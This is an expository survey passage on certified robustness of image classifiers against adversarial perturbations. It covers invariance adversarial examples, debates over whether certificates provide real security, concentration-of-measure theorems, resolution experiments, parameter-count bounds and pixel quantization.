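The same geometry explains why random noise rarely produces adversarial examples. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from x, and let u be the direction straight toward it. A perturbation reaches the boundary only if its component along u is at least r. An attacker who knows u needs a perturbation of norm r.

Noise has no preferred direction, so its squared components along d perpendicular directions, which add up to ‖h‖², each average ‖h‖²/d. The component along u is therefore typically about ‖h‖/√d, and the noise needs a norm of about r · √d to have a fair chance of crossing the decision boundary.

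For a flat boundary at ℓ2 distance 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise has these chances:

| Typical ℓ2 norm of the noise | Typical change per value, in grey levels | Chance of crossing the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1 in 67 million |
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.28% |
| 3 | 13.8 | 3.2% |
| 5.5 | 25 | 16% |

Noise ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation almost never changes the label.

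A similar factor appears in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose a score is the sum of all 3,072 values. If an attacker lowers every value by a, the score falls by 3,072 · a. If each value goes up or down by a at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 55 · a.

Stability under noise is therefore weak evidence of a large radius. Suppose a classifier keeps its label on a million noisy copies of an image, with noise of norm about 1. If the boundary is flat, the bounds used for smoothing imply with 99.9% confidence that the boundary is at least 4.35σ away, or 0.078. Without an assumption about the boundary's shape, the test guarantees no radius for this classifier.

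The factor √d assumes a flat boundary. If the boundary were a sphere of radius r around x, noise in any direction would cross it once its norm exceeded r. Separate theorems address how close the boundary must come to typical inputs.

### When a small change alters the true label

People want the label to stay the same near x because they assume that a small change doesn't alter what the image shows. This assumption can fail inside a certified ball.

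In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, they used a program to search for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and to build from it an altered image within the permitted distance of the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. The team then showed 40 people the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits, and counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

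| ℓ∞ limit | Successful, made by program | Successful, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the program-generated images at radius 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labelers on only about 60% of the images. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof of 87% certified accuracy was correct, but it applied to the original labels, which often no longer fitted the altered images.

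Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance adversarial examples, because the classifier's label stays the same when it should change. If a certificate for the correct label at x covers an image that people would label differently, it proves that the classifier mislabels that image. A larger certified radius can only add such errors. In the researchers' tests, an ordinary network's labels matched people's on 51% of the successful alterations at 0.4, compared with 8% for a network designed for robustness.

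Such a network can still do well on the test set, because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits that are almost entirely black and white. For instance, the number of pixels above half brightness helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and hardly changes under perturbations of 0.4, though it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

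Under a better measure of distance, an image would always be closer to images of its own class than to images of any other. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because a program with that distance and one labelled example of each class could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

The problem also affects photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original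 label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, at least two of the three raters made the same wrong choice as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object. On average, the raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. They did considerably better on the originals but still made mistakes, so some of the 727 images were probably hard to recognise before the attack. The sample of raters is also small, and attacks on very robust networks are especially likely to produce changes that people can see.

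The network had no certificate for these balls. But what an image shows doesn't depend on the network, so any classifier certified for the original label at radius 8/255 would also have to give the altered image that label.

### Counterexamples that a person would accept

An image can also look like two classes from the start, and then a change of label may be harmless. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often this happens with the verifier α,β-CROWN in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). They call a counterexample a false positive if its new label also reasonably describes the image, such as a 0 that looks like a 6.

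They inspected the counterexamples for one network per dataset by hand, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. By their counts, 79 of 695 (11.4%) were false positives on MNIST and 35 of 615 (5.7%) on CIFAR-10, so about nine in ten counterexamples at this radius were real errors. Their text gives 12.86% for MNIST, which doesn't match the counts.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement. Within the ball, the tested network could assign any label that at least three of nine other MNIST networks gave the original image. This lowered the share of false positives to about 3%, but the verifier found proofs for only 307 images, up from 294, so ambiguous digits were not the main reason the network failed.

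### Are the usual radii small enough?

People often reply to Tramèr and colleagues that 0.4 is an unusually large radius, and that most certificates cover changes too small to matter. The distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes seem to support this. They construct a classifier that is correct and robust at every training image up to half the smallest distance between classes, so half that distance is a natural limit for the radius.

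| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ size | Half the smallest class distance | Size at which people changed or lost the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3, for 21% of 100 digits |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.106 | 0.031, for about 7% of test images |

The radius of 0.4 on MNIST is above this limit, so balls around some digits of different classes overlap. The radius of 0.3 is below it, but people changed their labels for a fifth of the digits. On CIFAR-10, the limit is more than three times the size at which Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images.

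We can't settle this from class distances because they involve only images in the dataset. As *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out, separation shows only whether an example of another class lies within the radius. The altered digits that people relabelled are not in MNIST, and a dataset of tidy examples may contain nothing like them.

The reply is more convincing for the ℓ2 radii in common use. The invalid CIFAR-10 images are up to 1.74 from the originals in ℓ2 distance, while most certificates on that dataset have radii between 0.14 and 1. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple, a change with ℓ2 norm 19, while Hu and colleagues certify a radius of 1. These examples don't rule out a much smaller change that also alters the label, since nobody has searched every ball for one.

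Yang and colleagues' measurements can't confirm that these ℓ2 radii are safe. A distance of 0.212 in ℓ∞ guarantees only that the ℓ2 distance is at least 0.212. Half of that is 0.106, which is below the smallest usual radius of 0.14. The actual ℓ2 distances are probably far larger. For example, two photographs that differ by about 0.1 in each value are about 5.5 apart in ℓ2.

No positive radius is small enough to keep the true label unchanged around every possible image, because the true labels have a boundary too. The argument from connectedness applies to people's labels as well as a network's, even with "none of these" as an extra label. Somewhere between a clear 1 and a clear 7, an arbitrarily small change alters the true label. A fixed radius can be reasonable for clear images but not for ambiguous ones, and certified accuracy uses the same radius for both.

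Training a network to resist perturbations within even a modest radius may affect how it classifies inputs outside that radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that digit networks trained against perturbations smaller than 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on the altered digits, which lay farther away. No certificate covers those digits, so the result doesn't contradict one, but certified accuracy doesn't measure this drop in agreement.

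### Do certificates make a classifier secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". Their first premise is that altered inputs can have certificates too, so a certificate gives no information about whether an attack has taken place.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already proved in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that such a certificate is still useful, because a radius larger than any change the attacker could make shows that the attack didn't alter the prediction. The premise therefore matters less when the attacker's limit is known, and Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the prediction stays constant in that case.

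Mangal and colleagues also prove a guarantee about accuracy:

If the true label is constant within distance r of every natural input, accuracy under any attack of size at most r is at least the certified accuracy at r.

On every input that counts toward certified accuracy, the attack can't change the prediction, so the prediction stays correct as long as the true label doesn't change either. The MNIST experiment shows why this condition is necessary. At radius 0.4 the true label wasn't constant, and a classifier with 87% certified accuracy matched the true labels on 12% of images made by hand.

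Cullen and colleagues' second premise is that attackers needn't use the norm in the certificate. They can rotate an image, shift it or limit their changes in another norm. Simple examples show how poorly the ℓ2 norm matches what people notice. Changing one of an ImageNet image's 50,176 pixels from black to white has norm √3, or 1.73, which is outside a certified radius of 1. If an image's left half is black and its right half is white, moving the dividing line by one pixel changes 672 values from one extreme to the other. That change has norm 25.9, more than replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple.

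Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that critics find norm balls too weak as a model of attacks, because real attackers may make larger changes, such as putting stickers on a stop sign, and too strong, because attackers may be unable to control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within a norm ball as a minimum requirement, since a classifier that fails after an invisible change is unsafe whatever else it can withstand. Researchers can also apply the same methods to the angle of a rotation or to other parameters of a transformation.

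They doubt that anyone can define similarity of meaning precisely enough for a proof. If a second network judged whether two images were similar, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Zhou and colleagues mention the Wasserstein metric as another explicit distance. It measures how far brightness has to move across the image, so a small shift counts as a small change. They call the choice of an adequate metric an open problem.

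Third, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can shorten the search by looking only outside the ball. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Even with the certificate, an attacker still needs a perturbation at least as large as the radius.

Cullen and colleagues' last premise is that users may hear "guaranteed" and neglect other protections. They grant the objection that even partial protection improves security, but think a false sense of safety is likely to outweigh the gain. They don't measure how users react, and they call for research on it. They also want researchers to put radii in context, because a radius of 2 around an image may contain every other image in one dataset and none in another.

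The dispute is therefore more about what limits the attacker than about the proofs. An attacker who can submit any image has no reason to stay within the certified radius of an original. A certificate is more useful when something else keeps the change small, such as a sensor with a known maximum error or a person who compares the altered file with the original. Users can then measure the likely changes with the certificate's norm and check whether they fall within the radius.

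## Whether high dimension forces decision boundaries close to the data

A certified radius can't be larger than the robustness radius, so better certificates won't help if the robustness radius is tiny at almost every input. Several theorems seem to show that it has to be, for every possible classifier, once the inputs have thousands of dimensions. The argument has three premises:

1. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point is close to any region that fills at least half of the cube.
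2. At most one label can fill more than half of the cube. For every other label, the inputs with different labels fill at least half.
3. The data of each class are spread out, so a region with hardly any volume also contains hardly any data.

It follows that almost every input of such a class is either already mislabeled or close to an input with a different label. The first premise is a theorem, and the second follows from simple counting. Most of the dispute is about the third, which is a claim about data.

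### Concentration of measure

Mathematicians call the first premise concentration of measure. For example, suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and suppose the image's d values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Their sum has mean d/2 and standard deviation √(d/12). The ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary is the absolute difference between the sum and d/2, divided by √d. The √d cancels, so this distance is typically about √(1/12), or 0.29, whatever d is.

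| Number of values d | Typical distance to the boundary | Typical distance between two random images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.29 | 22.6 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 0.29 | 158 |

As d grows, random points in the cube get farther apart, but their typical distance to the boundary stays about the same. With 3,072 values per image, 99% of random images are within 0.74 of the boundary, and changing every value by 1.3 grey levels is typically enough to cross it.

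Changing the boundary's shape doesn't move it much farther from the images. For example, a classifier that checks only whether the first value is above 0.5 has a boundary within 0.5 of every image.

### The theorem for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a bound that holds for every classifier on the cube. Let U be the highest density of a class relative to the uniform distribution, so that U = 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose the classifier gives the label of this class to at most half of the cube, and draw an input at random from the class. Then

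With probability at least 1 − U · e^(−πr²) / (2πr), the input is misclassified or has a differently labelled input within ℓ2 distance r.

The paper uses ε for the distance r and mistakenly prints 2π in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this to π, based on the proof.

The proof compares the cube with a Gaussian cloud:

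1. The inputs with any other label fill at least half of the cube.
2. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is never above 1/√(2π), so two Gaussian vectors at distance √(2π) · r become points at most r apart.
3. Take any set in the Gaussian cloud and add every point within a given distance of it. Among all sets with the same probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows the least. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a ball has the smallest surface for its volume.
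4. A half-space with probability 1/2 grows to Φ(√(2π) · r). The points of the cube that are more than r away from every other label therefore have a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) · r), which is less than e^(−πr²)/(2πr).
5. A class with density at most U has at most U times that share of its data there.

The formula doesn't contain the dimension d. The result is about high dimension only because a distance of 1 or 2 is small compared with √d, the diagonal of the unit cube, when d is large.

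| r | Share of inputs at risk if U = 1 | Value of U at which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 85.5% | 6.9 |
| 1 | at least 99.3% | 145 |
| 2 | at least 99.99997% | 3.6 million |

The theorem has limited implications for security, partly because a classifier can be correct when it gives two nearby images different labels. The brightness classifier is correct on every image by definition, so when its label changes between nearby images, the true label has changed too.

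Second, the guarantee is weak in the ℓ∞ norm, where the perturbations of interest are much smaller than 1. The classifier that checks only the first value has an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, or 64 grey levels, whatever the input dimension. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets grow almost as slowly as their bound allows, so a better proof wouldn't remove this weakness. They do get a strong result for attacks that change only a few values. If U = 1, changing 150 of 3,072 values is enough for at least 99.87% of the inputs.

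Abstention, as in GloRo networks, avoids the second premise, because a classifier that labels only a small part of the cube can keep regions with different labels far apart.

### Starting from a small set of errors

Other theorems show that if a classifier misclassifies some inputs, most inputs are close to a misclassified one. Gilmer and colleagues proved this for data on two concentric spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved it for any distribution with strong enough concentration, including the uniform distribution on a cube.

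The inequality for the cube guarantees that if errors fill 1% of the cube, half of all points are within 0.93 of an error and 99% are within 1.86. If errors are ten thousand times rarer, filling one millionth of the cube, these distances grow only to 1.90 and 2.82.

The nearby inputs in these theorems are misclassified, so a change in the true label can't account for the change in prediction. The theorems don't apply to a perfect classifier, because they assume some errors.

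Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the idea to noisy copies of a single image. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the errors form a half-space, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the smoothing radius σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) with pA = 1 − μ, which is exact for a flat boundary. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate μ of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

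Ford and colleagues tested whether networks behave like this by measuring the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate and comparing it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to the formula's predictions. The network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

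The match is only approximate, as one photograph of a panda shows. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, this rate would place it 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, and an attack allowed to reach any class found one at 0.024. The error rate for one class therefore gives no lower limit on the distance to other classes.

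Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This bound holds for an error set of any shape, and half-spaces attain it. At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate of at most about 1 in 3.5 million.

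This bound doesn't apply to the clean image, because the decision boundary could be a sphere centered on it. If a classifier mislabels everything outside a sphere of radius 5.71 around a CIFAR-10 image, it gets about 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, and the median copy is only about 0.17 from an error.

### The limit as the radius shrinks to 0

The theorems so far concern fixed distances. A limit as the distance goes to zero describes how quickly inputs become vulnerable when an attacker can make only very small changes.

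Take a problem with two classes, and let m(r) be the share of the data that the classifier labels correctly but that a perturbation smaller than r can push across the boundary. As r shrinks, m(r) shrinks to 0 as well, but for a smooth boundary the ratio m(r)/r usually has a positive limit. This limit is a weighted surface area. Each piece of the boundary counts in proportion to the density of correctly labelled data just next to it, added over both sides. If B is the limit, then

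> For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |m(r)/r − B| < ε whenever 0 < r < δ.

The "0 <" is necessary here, since the ratio has no value at r = 0. For the brightness classifier on random images with thousands of values, the numbers are:

| r | m(r) | m(r)/r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 2.71 |
| 0.01 | 2.76% | 2.76 |
| limit | – | 2 · √(6/π) ≈ 2.764 |

Isoperimetry limits how small B can be. The bound Φ(√(2π) · r) equals 1/2 at r = 0 and has slope 1 there, so a boundary that cuts the cube into two equal halves has an area of at least 1. B counts both sides of the boundary, so it is at least 2 for uniform data in any dimension. The classifier that checks only the first value reaches this minimum.

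Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove a limit theorem in which the boundary may also move as r shrinks, which can change the limiting value. Suppose inputs lie between −1 and 1, class 1 has density 1 to the left of 0, and class 0 has density 1 to the right. With the boundary at 0, attackers can reach data on both sides, and the ratio is 2 for every small r. If the boundary moves slightly to the right, only class 0 has data next to it, and the ratio falls to 1 once r is small enough, but the inputs between 0 and the new boundary are misclassified.

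Some boundaries arbitrarily close to 0 have ratio 1, so the Γ-limit, the kind of limit Bungert and Stinson use, is 1 rather than 2 for the boundary at 0. When the densities are continuous, this difference disappears and the weight is the total density of the data.

This kind of limit is useful because it implies a result about training. Under a smoothness condition, some sequence of classifiers with the lowest error under attacks of size r converges, as r shrinks to zero, to a classifier with the smallest weighted boundary among those with the lowest ordinary error.

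The limit B can't replace a certificate, because it describes the curve only near r = 0. At r = 1, multiplying B by r would predict that 276% of the images are at risk. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) gives a related growth law for radii above 0. If the attacker's radius rises from r to r + t, the newly vulnerable share in each regular part of the data lies between two constant multiples of t^γ for small t. In the ordinary case, where the distance to the boundary changes at a steady rate across the data, γ is 1. The law holds for almost every r under regularity assumptions, but the constants for a trained network are unknown.

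### How little volume images fill

Existing certificates refute the third premise for ImageNet with a small U. The smoothing method of Xia and colleagues certified 29.0% of a sample of ImageNet images at ℓ2 radius 2. Under the theorem, at most U · 2.8 · 10⁻⁷ of a class can be correctly classified and safe at that distance. If the sample is representative, at least one class must have a U above a million.

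The true values are probably far larger. Suppose a class fills a cube with sides of 0.5. Its density is 2^d, and for d = 3,072 the theorem gives no guarantee until r reaches about 26, almost half the diagonal of the whole cube. If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to each pixel makes the density finite again, but with so many dimensions, U can still be enormous when the noise is small.

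Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a theorem by Pal and colleagues that makes this exception precise. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its data in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−ad), where the rate a depends on the size of the perturbations. Small volume isn't sufficient, because two classes in thin regions can still lie close together. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, as in Yang and colleagues' construction for separated data.

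Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this volume for three sets of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of 10 image generators made each one.

For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligning it with the directions in which the images vary most. They then computed λ = −ln(volume)/d. The box has the same volume as a d-dimensional cube with sides of length e^(−λ).

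| Images in the box | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

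For an average VegSeed class, the equivalent cube has sides of 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96. Because the sides shrink as d grows, the volume falls faster than exponentially.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Fitting the box requires more images than dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 altered copies per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, nearly as many as there are copies, and the box may be too thin in directions where the few originals barely vary. The boxes around all classes together shrink nearly as fast as those around single classes. Most of the effect is therefore common to all the images, probably because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution.

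Even the smallest class average, 0.80, is too large for the theorem to be useful. If the class has a density that matches its box, the theorem gives a guarantee only when the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π, or 0.25, which is a typical change of half the brightness range. The attacks in the same paper needed mean squared changes of about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴.

### Do higher resolutions make attacks easier?

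A theorem that gives no guarantee does not settle how trained networks behave. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prepared all three datasets at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side by shrinking larger originals, so the content stayed the same across resolutions. They used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier on top of the CLIP image encoder. Each design had four versions: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and a denoiser in front. Across the four resolutions and three datasets, this made 192 trained networks.

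For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then recorded the mean squared distortion that was enough for 90% of the images. The table gives this distortion for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution, along with the typical change and the ℓ2 distance. The typical change, in grey levels, is the square root of the distortion, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the product of d and the distortion.

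| Dataset | Pixels per side | Mean squared distortion | Typical change per value, in grey levels | Total ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 64 | 6.67 · 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 | 2.86 |
| VegSeed | 128 | 1.00 · 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 | 2.22 |
| VegSeed | 256 | 7.36 · 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 | 3.80 |
| VegSeed | 400 | 4.32 · 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | 64 | 3.15 · 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 1.97 |
| Food-30 | 128 | 1.49 · 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 | 2.71 |
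| Food-30 | 256 | 8.65 · 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 4.12 |
| Food-30 | 400 | 5.66 · 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | 7.11 · 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 | 0.93 |
| ResynthDB | 128 | 3.75 · 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| ResynthDB | 256 | 6.48 · 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 | 1.13 |
| ResynthDB | 400 | 3.28 · 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 1.25 |

From 64 to 400 pixels, the distortion fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. But the total ℓ2 distance, which an ℓ2 certificate bounds, was larger at 400 pixels than at 64 on all three datasets. The distance could rise while each value changed less because there were 39 times as many values.

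"Easier" therefore means that the attack is harder to see. In the ℓ2 norm, attackers had to move farther.

Results are less uniform for the same network design at 64 and 400 pixels. On Food-30, the ℓ2 distance was larger at the higher resolution for all 16 combinations of design and defence. On ResynthDB, it rose for 8, fell for 7 and stayed the same for 1. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32, so that network became more fragile by either measure. All these distances come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true distance to the decision boundary.

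Shafahi and colleagues give a useful standard for judging such numbers. They enlarge MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and prove that the ℓ2 distance needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly the factor b. For one direction of the proof, they average each block, as in Cohen and colleagues' argument about noise and resolution, and apply a classifier for small images to the result. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of norm b · r to at most r. The mean squared distortion per pixel stays the same, so by that measure the extra dimensions don't change the best possible robustness.

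Networks with ordinary training became more fragile on enlarged MNIST images, but with adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the network doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 by 56 MNIST images (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, so the variety of the images mattered more than their dimension.

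By this standard, the ℓ2 distances in the 2026 experiment should have grown by a factor of 6.25 between 64 and 400 pixels. They grew by factors of 1.6 on VegSeed, 2.6 on Food-30 and 1.3 on ResynthDB, so the high-resolution networks were less robust than they could have been. On VegSeed, averaging 4 by 4 blocks of a 256-pixel image and classifying the result with the best 64-pixel network would give a distance of about 11.5, compared with 3.80 for the best network trained at 256 pixels. This estimate assumes that the small images are exact block averages, but the researchers shrank them by a slightly different method.

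The averaging classifier loses detail, and the low-resolution networks typically had lower accuracy on unaltered images. The traces that identify a generator in ResynthDB may be faint and fine, so averaging could remove them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that such weak cues explain why the distortion fell most on ResynthDB. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks causes the overall trend. The averaging argument rules out high dimension alone as the cause wherever a small version of the image is enough to classify it.

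They also studied targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. If that label fills at least a share V of the cube, concentration implies that the attacker needs at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) more ℓ2 distance than the earlier bound, which is about 1.5 when V is one in a thousand. This theorem also assumes spread-out data, so it doesn't apply directly to real images. In the experiments, the average targeted attack at 64 pixels needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared distortion of an untargeted one. At 400 pixels the ratio fell to 2.2 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30 but rose to 3.9 on ResynthDB.

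### How many parameters a large radius needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, a network may be too small to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) relates smoothness to the number of parameters. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples more closely than the noise allows for new data. Then, for sufficiently spread-out data, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

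√(n · d / p).

When the number of parameters p is close to the number of training examples n, the Lipschitz constant grows like √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping it bounded takes about n · d parameters, which is the number of values in the whole training set, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

The law applies to functions with real-valued outputs, but a label function has no Lipschitz constant, and rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces smoothness with S, the average robustness radius over the data. Its theorem covers two classes and a finite collection of classifiers. In the theorem, p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the collection and is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

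Suppose every classifier in the collection has an error of at least η on new data, for example because some labels are random. If p is at least n and n is large enough, then with high probability any classifier whose training error is at least η below the best possible error on new data satisfies

> S < max( (3K/η) · √(c · p/(n · d)), √((8c/d) · ln(6K/η)) ).

K is a fixed constant, and c describes how spread out the data are. The first term is usually larger, so a large average radius again requires p on the order of n · d. The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is the robustness radius with a minus sign on one side. Like the radius, it has Lipschitz constant 1.

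The condition on the data is isoperimetry, which requires every function with Lipschitz constant L to deviate from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 · e^(−d·t²/(2c·L²)). If the data as a whole satisfy this condition, the signed distance to the decision boundary must also stay close to its average, so a classifier that often predicts each of the two labels can't have an average radius much above √(c/d), however many parameters it has. Von Berg and colleagues note that the theorem extends to mixtures, such as a separate cloud for each class, where larger radii are possible. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension can replace d, and the estimate of 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10 may be far too high.

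Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training examples. S, estimated with attacks, rose with width before levelling off. For fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, the margin divided by an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant also rose, so the certified radii grew as well as the distances that attacks found. S also rose with width on MNIST in networks built from step functions, whose scores are discontinuous.

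These networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they are far from the classifiers with the best certificates. The law also gives only a necessary network size. Whether training a classifier with n · d parameters produces a large radius is still open.

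## Pixels, tokens and rounded arithmetic

The theorems so far concern real numbers and exact arithmetic. But a stored photograph is a list of whole numbers, a text is a list of characters, and a running network rounds the result of almost every calculation.

### Every classifier of 8-bit images is continuous

An 8-bit image stores each value as k/255, where k is a whole number from 0 to 255. Two different images therefore differ by at least 1/255 in some value, and an open ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 contains only the image at its centre. So δ = 1/255 satisfies the ε–δ definition of continuity for every ε. The same δ works at every image and for every label function, so every classifier on 8-bit images is uniformly continuous, even one that gives each image a fixed label chosen at random.

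A continuous classifier on a box is constant, but that theorem requires a connected domain. The 8-bit images are isolated points, so a classifier on them can be continuous without being constant. The label function on these points even has a Lipschitz constant. If different labels are at distance 1, L = 255 works in the ℓ∞ norm, but it certifies only a radius of 1/255, and no other image lies closer than that.

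The definition of a limit does not work here because it excludes x itself. With δ = 1/255, there are no points left to check, so every label counts as a limit of F at every image. Mathematicians avoid this by defining limits only at points that other points of the domain come arbitrarily close to.

So for 8-bit images, continuity doesn't distinguish a robust classifier from a fragile one. Only the size of the radius does.

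### What a radius covers on the pixel grid

In grey levels, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers every perturbation whose squared changes add up to less than 36², or 1,296. Up to 1,295 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can then change by one level, or 1,296 if the certificate includes the edge of the ball. With open balls, the usual radii cover these changes:

| ℓ2 radius | Values that can change by one level | Values that can change by two levels | Largest change of a single value |
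|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 1,295 | 323 | 35 levels |
| 72/255 | all 3,072 | 1,295 | 71 levels |
| 108/255 | all 3,072 | 2,915 | 107 levels |

The ball now contains finitely many images, but far too many to check one by one. Changing exactly 1,295 values by one level each already gives more than 10^1,290 images, if the original has no pure black or white values.

The grid can make a certificate slightly stronger. An ℓ∞ radius of 2.3 levels covers all changes of up to two levels, so it is as good as a radius of 3. The grid can also make a converted radius useless. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66 levels, and no other image lies within that ℓ∞ distance.

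### When real numbers are the better model

Interval bounds, linear relaxations and Lipschitz constants all work with continuous ranges, and a proof for every real point in a ball also covers the grid points in it. But a counterexample may have fractional grey levels that no stored image has. Suppose a classifier has a single input value and changes its label at 2.5 levels. At 0, the robustness radius is 2.5 levels on the real line and 3 on the grid. With more input values, a thin region of another label could lie entirely between the grid points, and the two radii could differ by much more.

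Many programs also resize or rescale an image before the network receives it, which moves the values off the original grid. Other data, such as physical measurements, may have no grid.

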